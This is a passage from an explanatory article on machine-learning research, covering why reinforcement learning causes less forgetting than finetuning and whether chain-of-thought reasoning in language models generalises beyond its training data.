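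3. Reinforcement learning samples these attempts and favours the correct ones. If it removes the wrong attempts and keeps the proportions of the rest, the two methods end up at 75% and 25%.
4. No other set of responses that is always correct is closer to the original model. For any such distribution q,

D(q ‖ p₀) = log(1/s) + D(q ‖ q*)

where s is the original chance of success and q* the distribution from step 3. The last term is zero only when q equals q*. Here s is 0.4, so the smallest possible divergence is 0.92.

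5. Finetuning moves the model towards whatever solutions the developer supplies. If they all multiply by 3/2, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30, although the answers are equally correct.

The argument has a gap, because step 1 puts the original model first in the divergence and steps 4 and 5 put it second. In the small network, the version with the original model second predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation. The proof that repeated updates lead to the closest solution also assumes a mathematically convenient family of models, which large neural networks don't form.

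Two experiments still support the explanation. In the small network, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model, and finetuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, finetuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The advantage therefore comes from which responses the model learns, and a developer could in principle get it from finetuning.

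Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from penalising wrong attempts. On science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Forgetting was about as high as with ordinary finetuning when they used a method that penalised wrong answers written by another model.

Huan and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On IF-Eval prompts, GRPO moved their model 0.019 from the original, while finetuning on Qwen3-32B's direct responses moved it 0.283. But sampling from the student is not enough by itself, since SDPO also does this and usually lowered accuracy in subjects outside its training, perhaps because its informed teacher can pull the student far from its usual responses.

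### Does the reasoning stop where the training data stops?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) is more pessimistic. Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as shifting the letters of a short string along the alphabet. They then changed the task, the length or the format. The models could write fluent steps that did not follow from one another. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from training and becomes "a brittle mirage" outside them.

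Sean Goedecke objected in a blog post that the model was small, with only about 600,000 parameters, roughly 1/12,000 as many as Olmo-3-7B. It was also trained only on these puzzles, so it had no other knowledge to use when a puzzle changed.

Ren and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. They trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same mathematics traces. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across many subjects, the 4- and 8-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model improved very little or got worse. The smallest model also kept writing long responses, as if it had learned only the appearance of reasoning. If transfer varies this much between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, a failure to transfer at 600,000 parameters is weak evidence about large models.

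Current models also cope with many small changes, such as those in the mathematical and symbolic questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. Gemini 4 Carbon almost always answered these questions correctly at high effort. But the questions are easy for people, so they don't test how far reasoning extends to harder problems.

The evidence on harder problems is less favourable. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which thinking models wrote more as problems got harder, but past a certain difficulty wrote less, even though they had tokens left. Another study they cite found that the length of a reasoning trace often depends on how close the problem is to the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs. Both results fit the idea that models reason best on familiar kinds of problem.

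The paper is probably right that training data shapes how models reason, since Wang and colleagues made "chicken" a reasoning cue by editing that data. It is much less convincing about how narrow the limits are, because traces from a number game improved a larger model's answers to science questions. A better test would be to remove one whole kind of problem from a large model's training data and check whether the model could still solve it.
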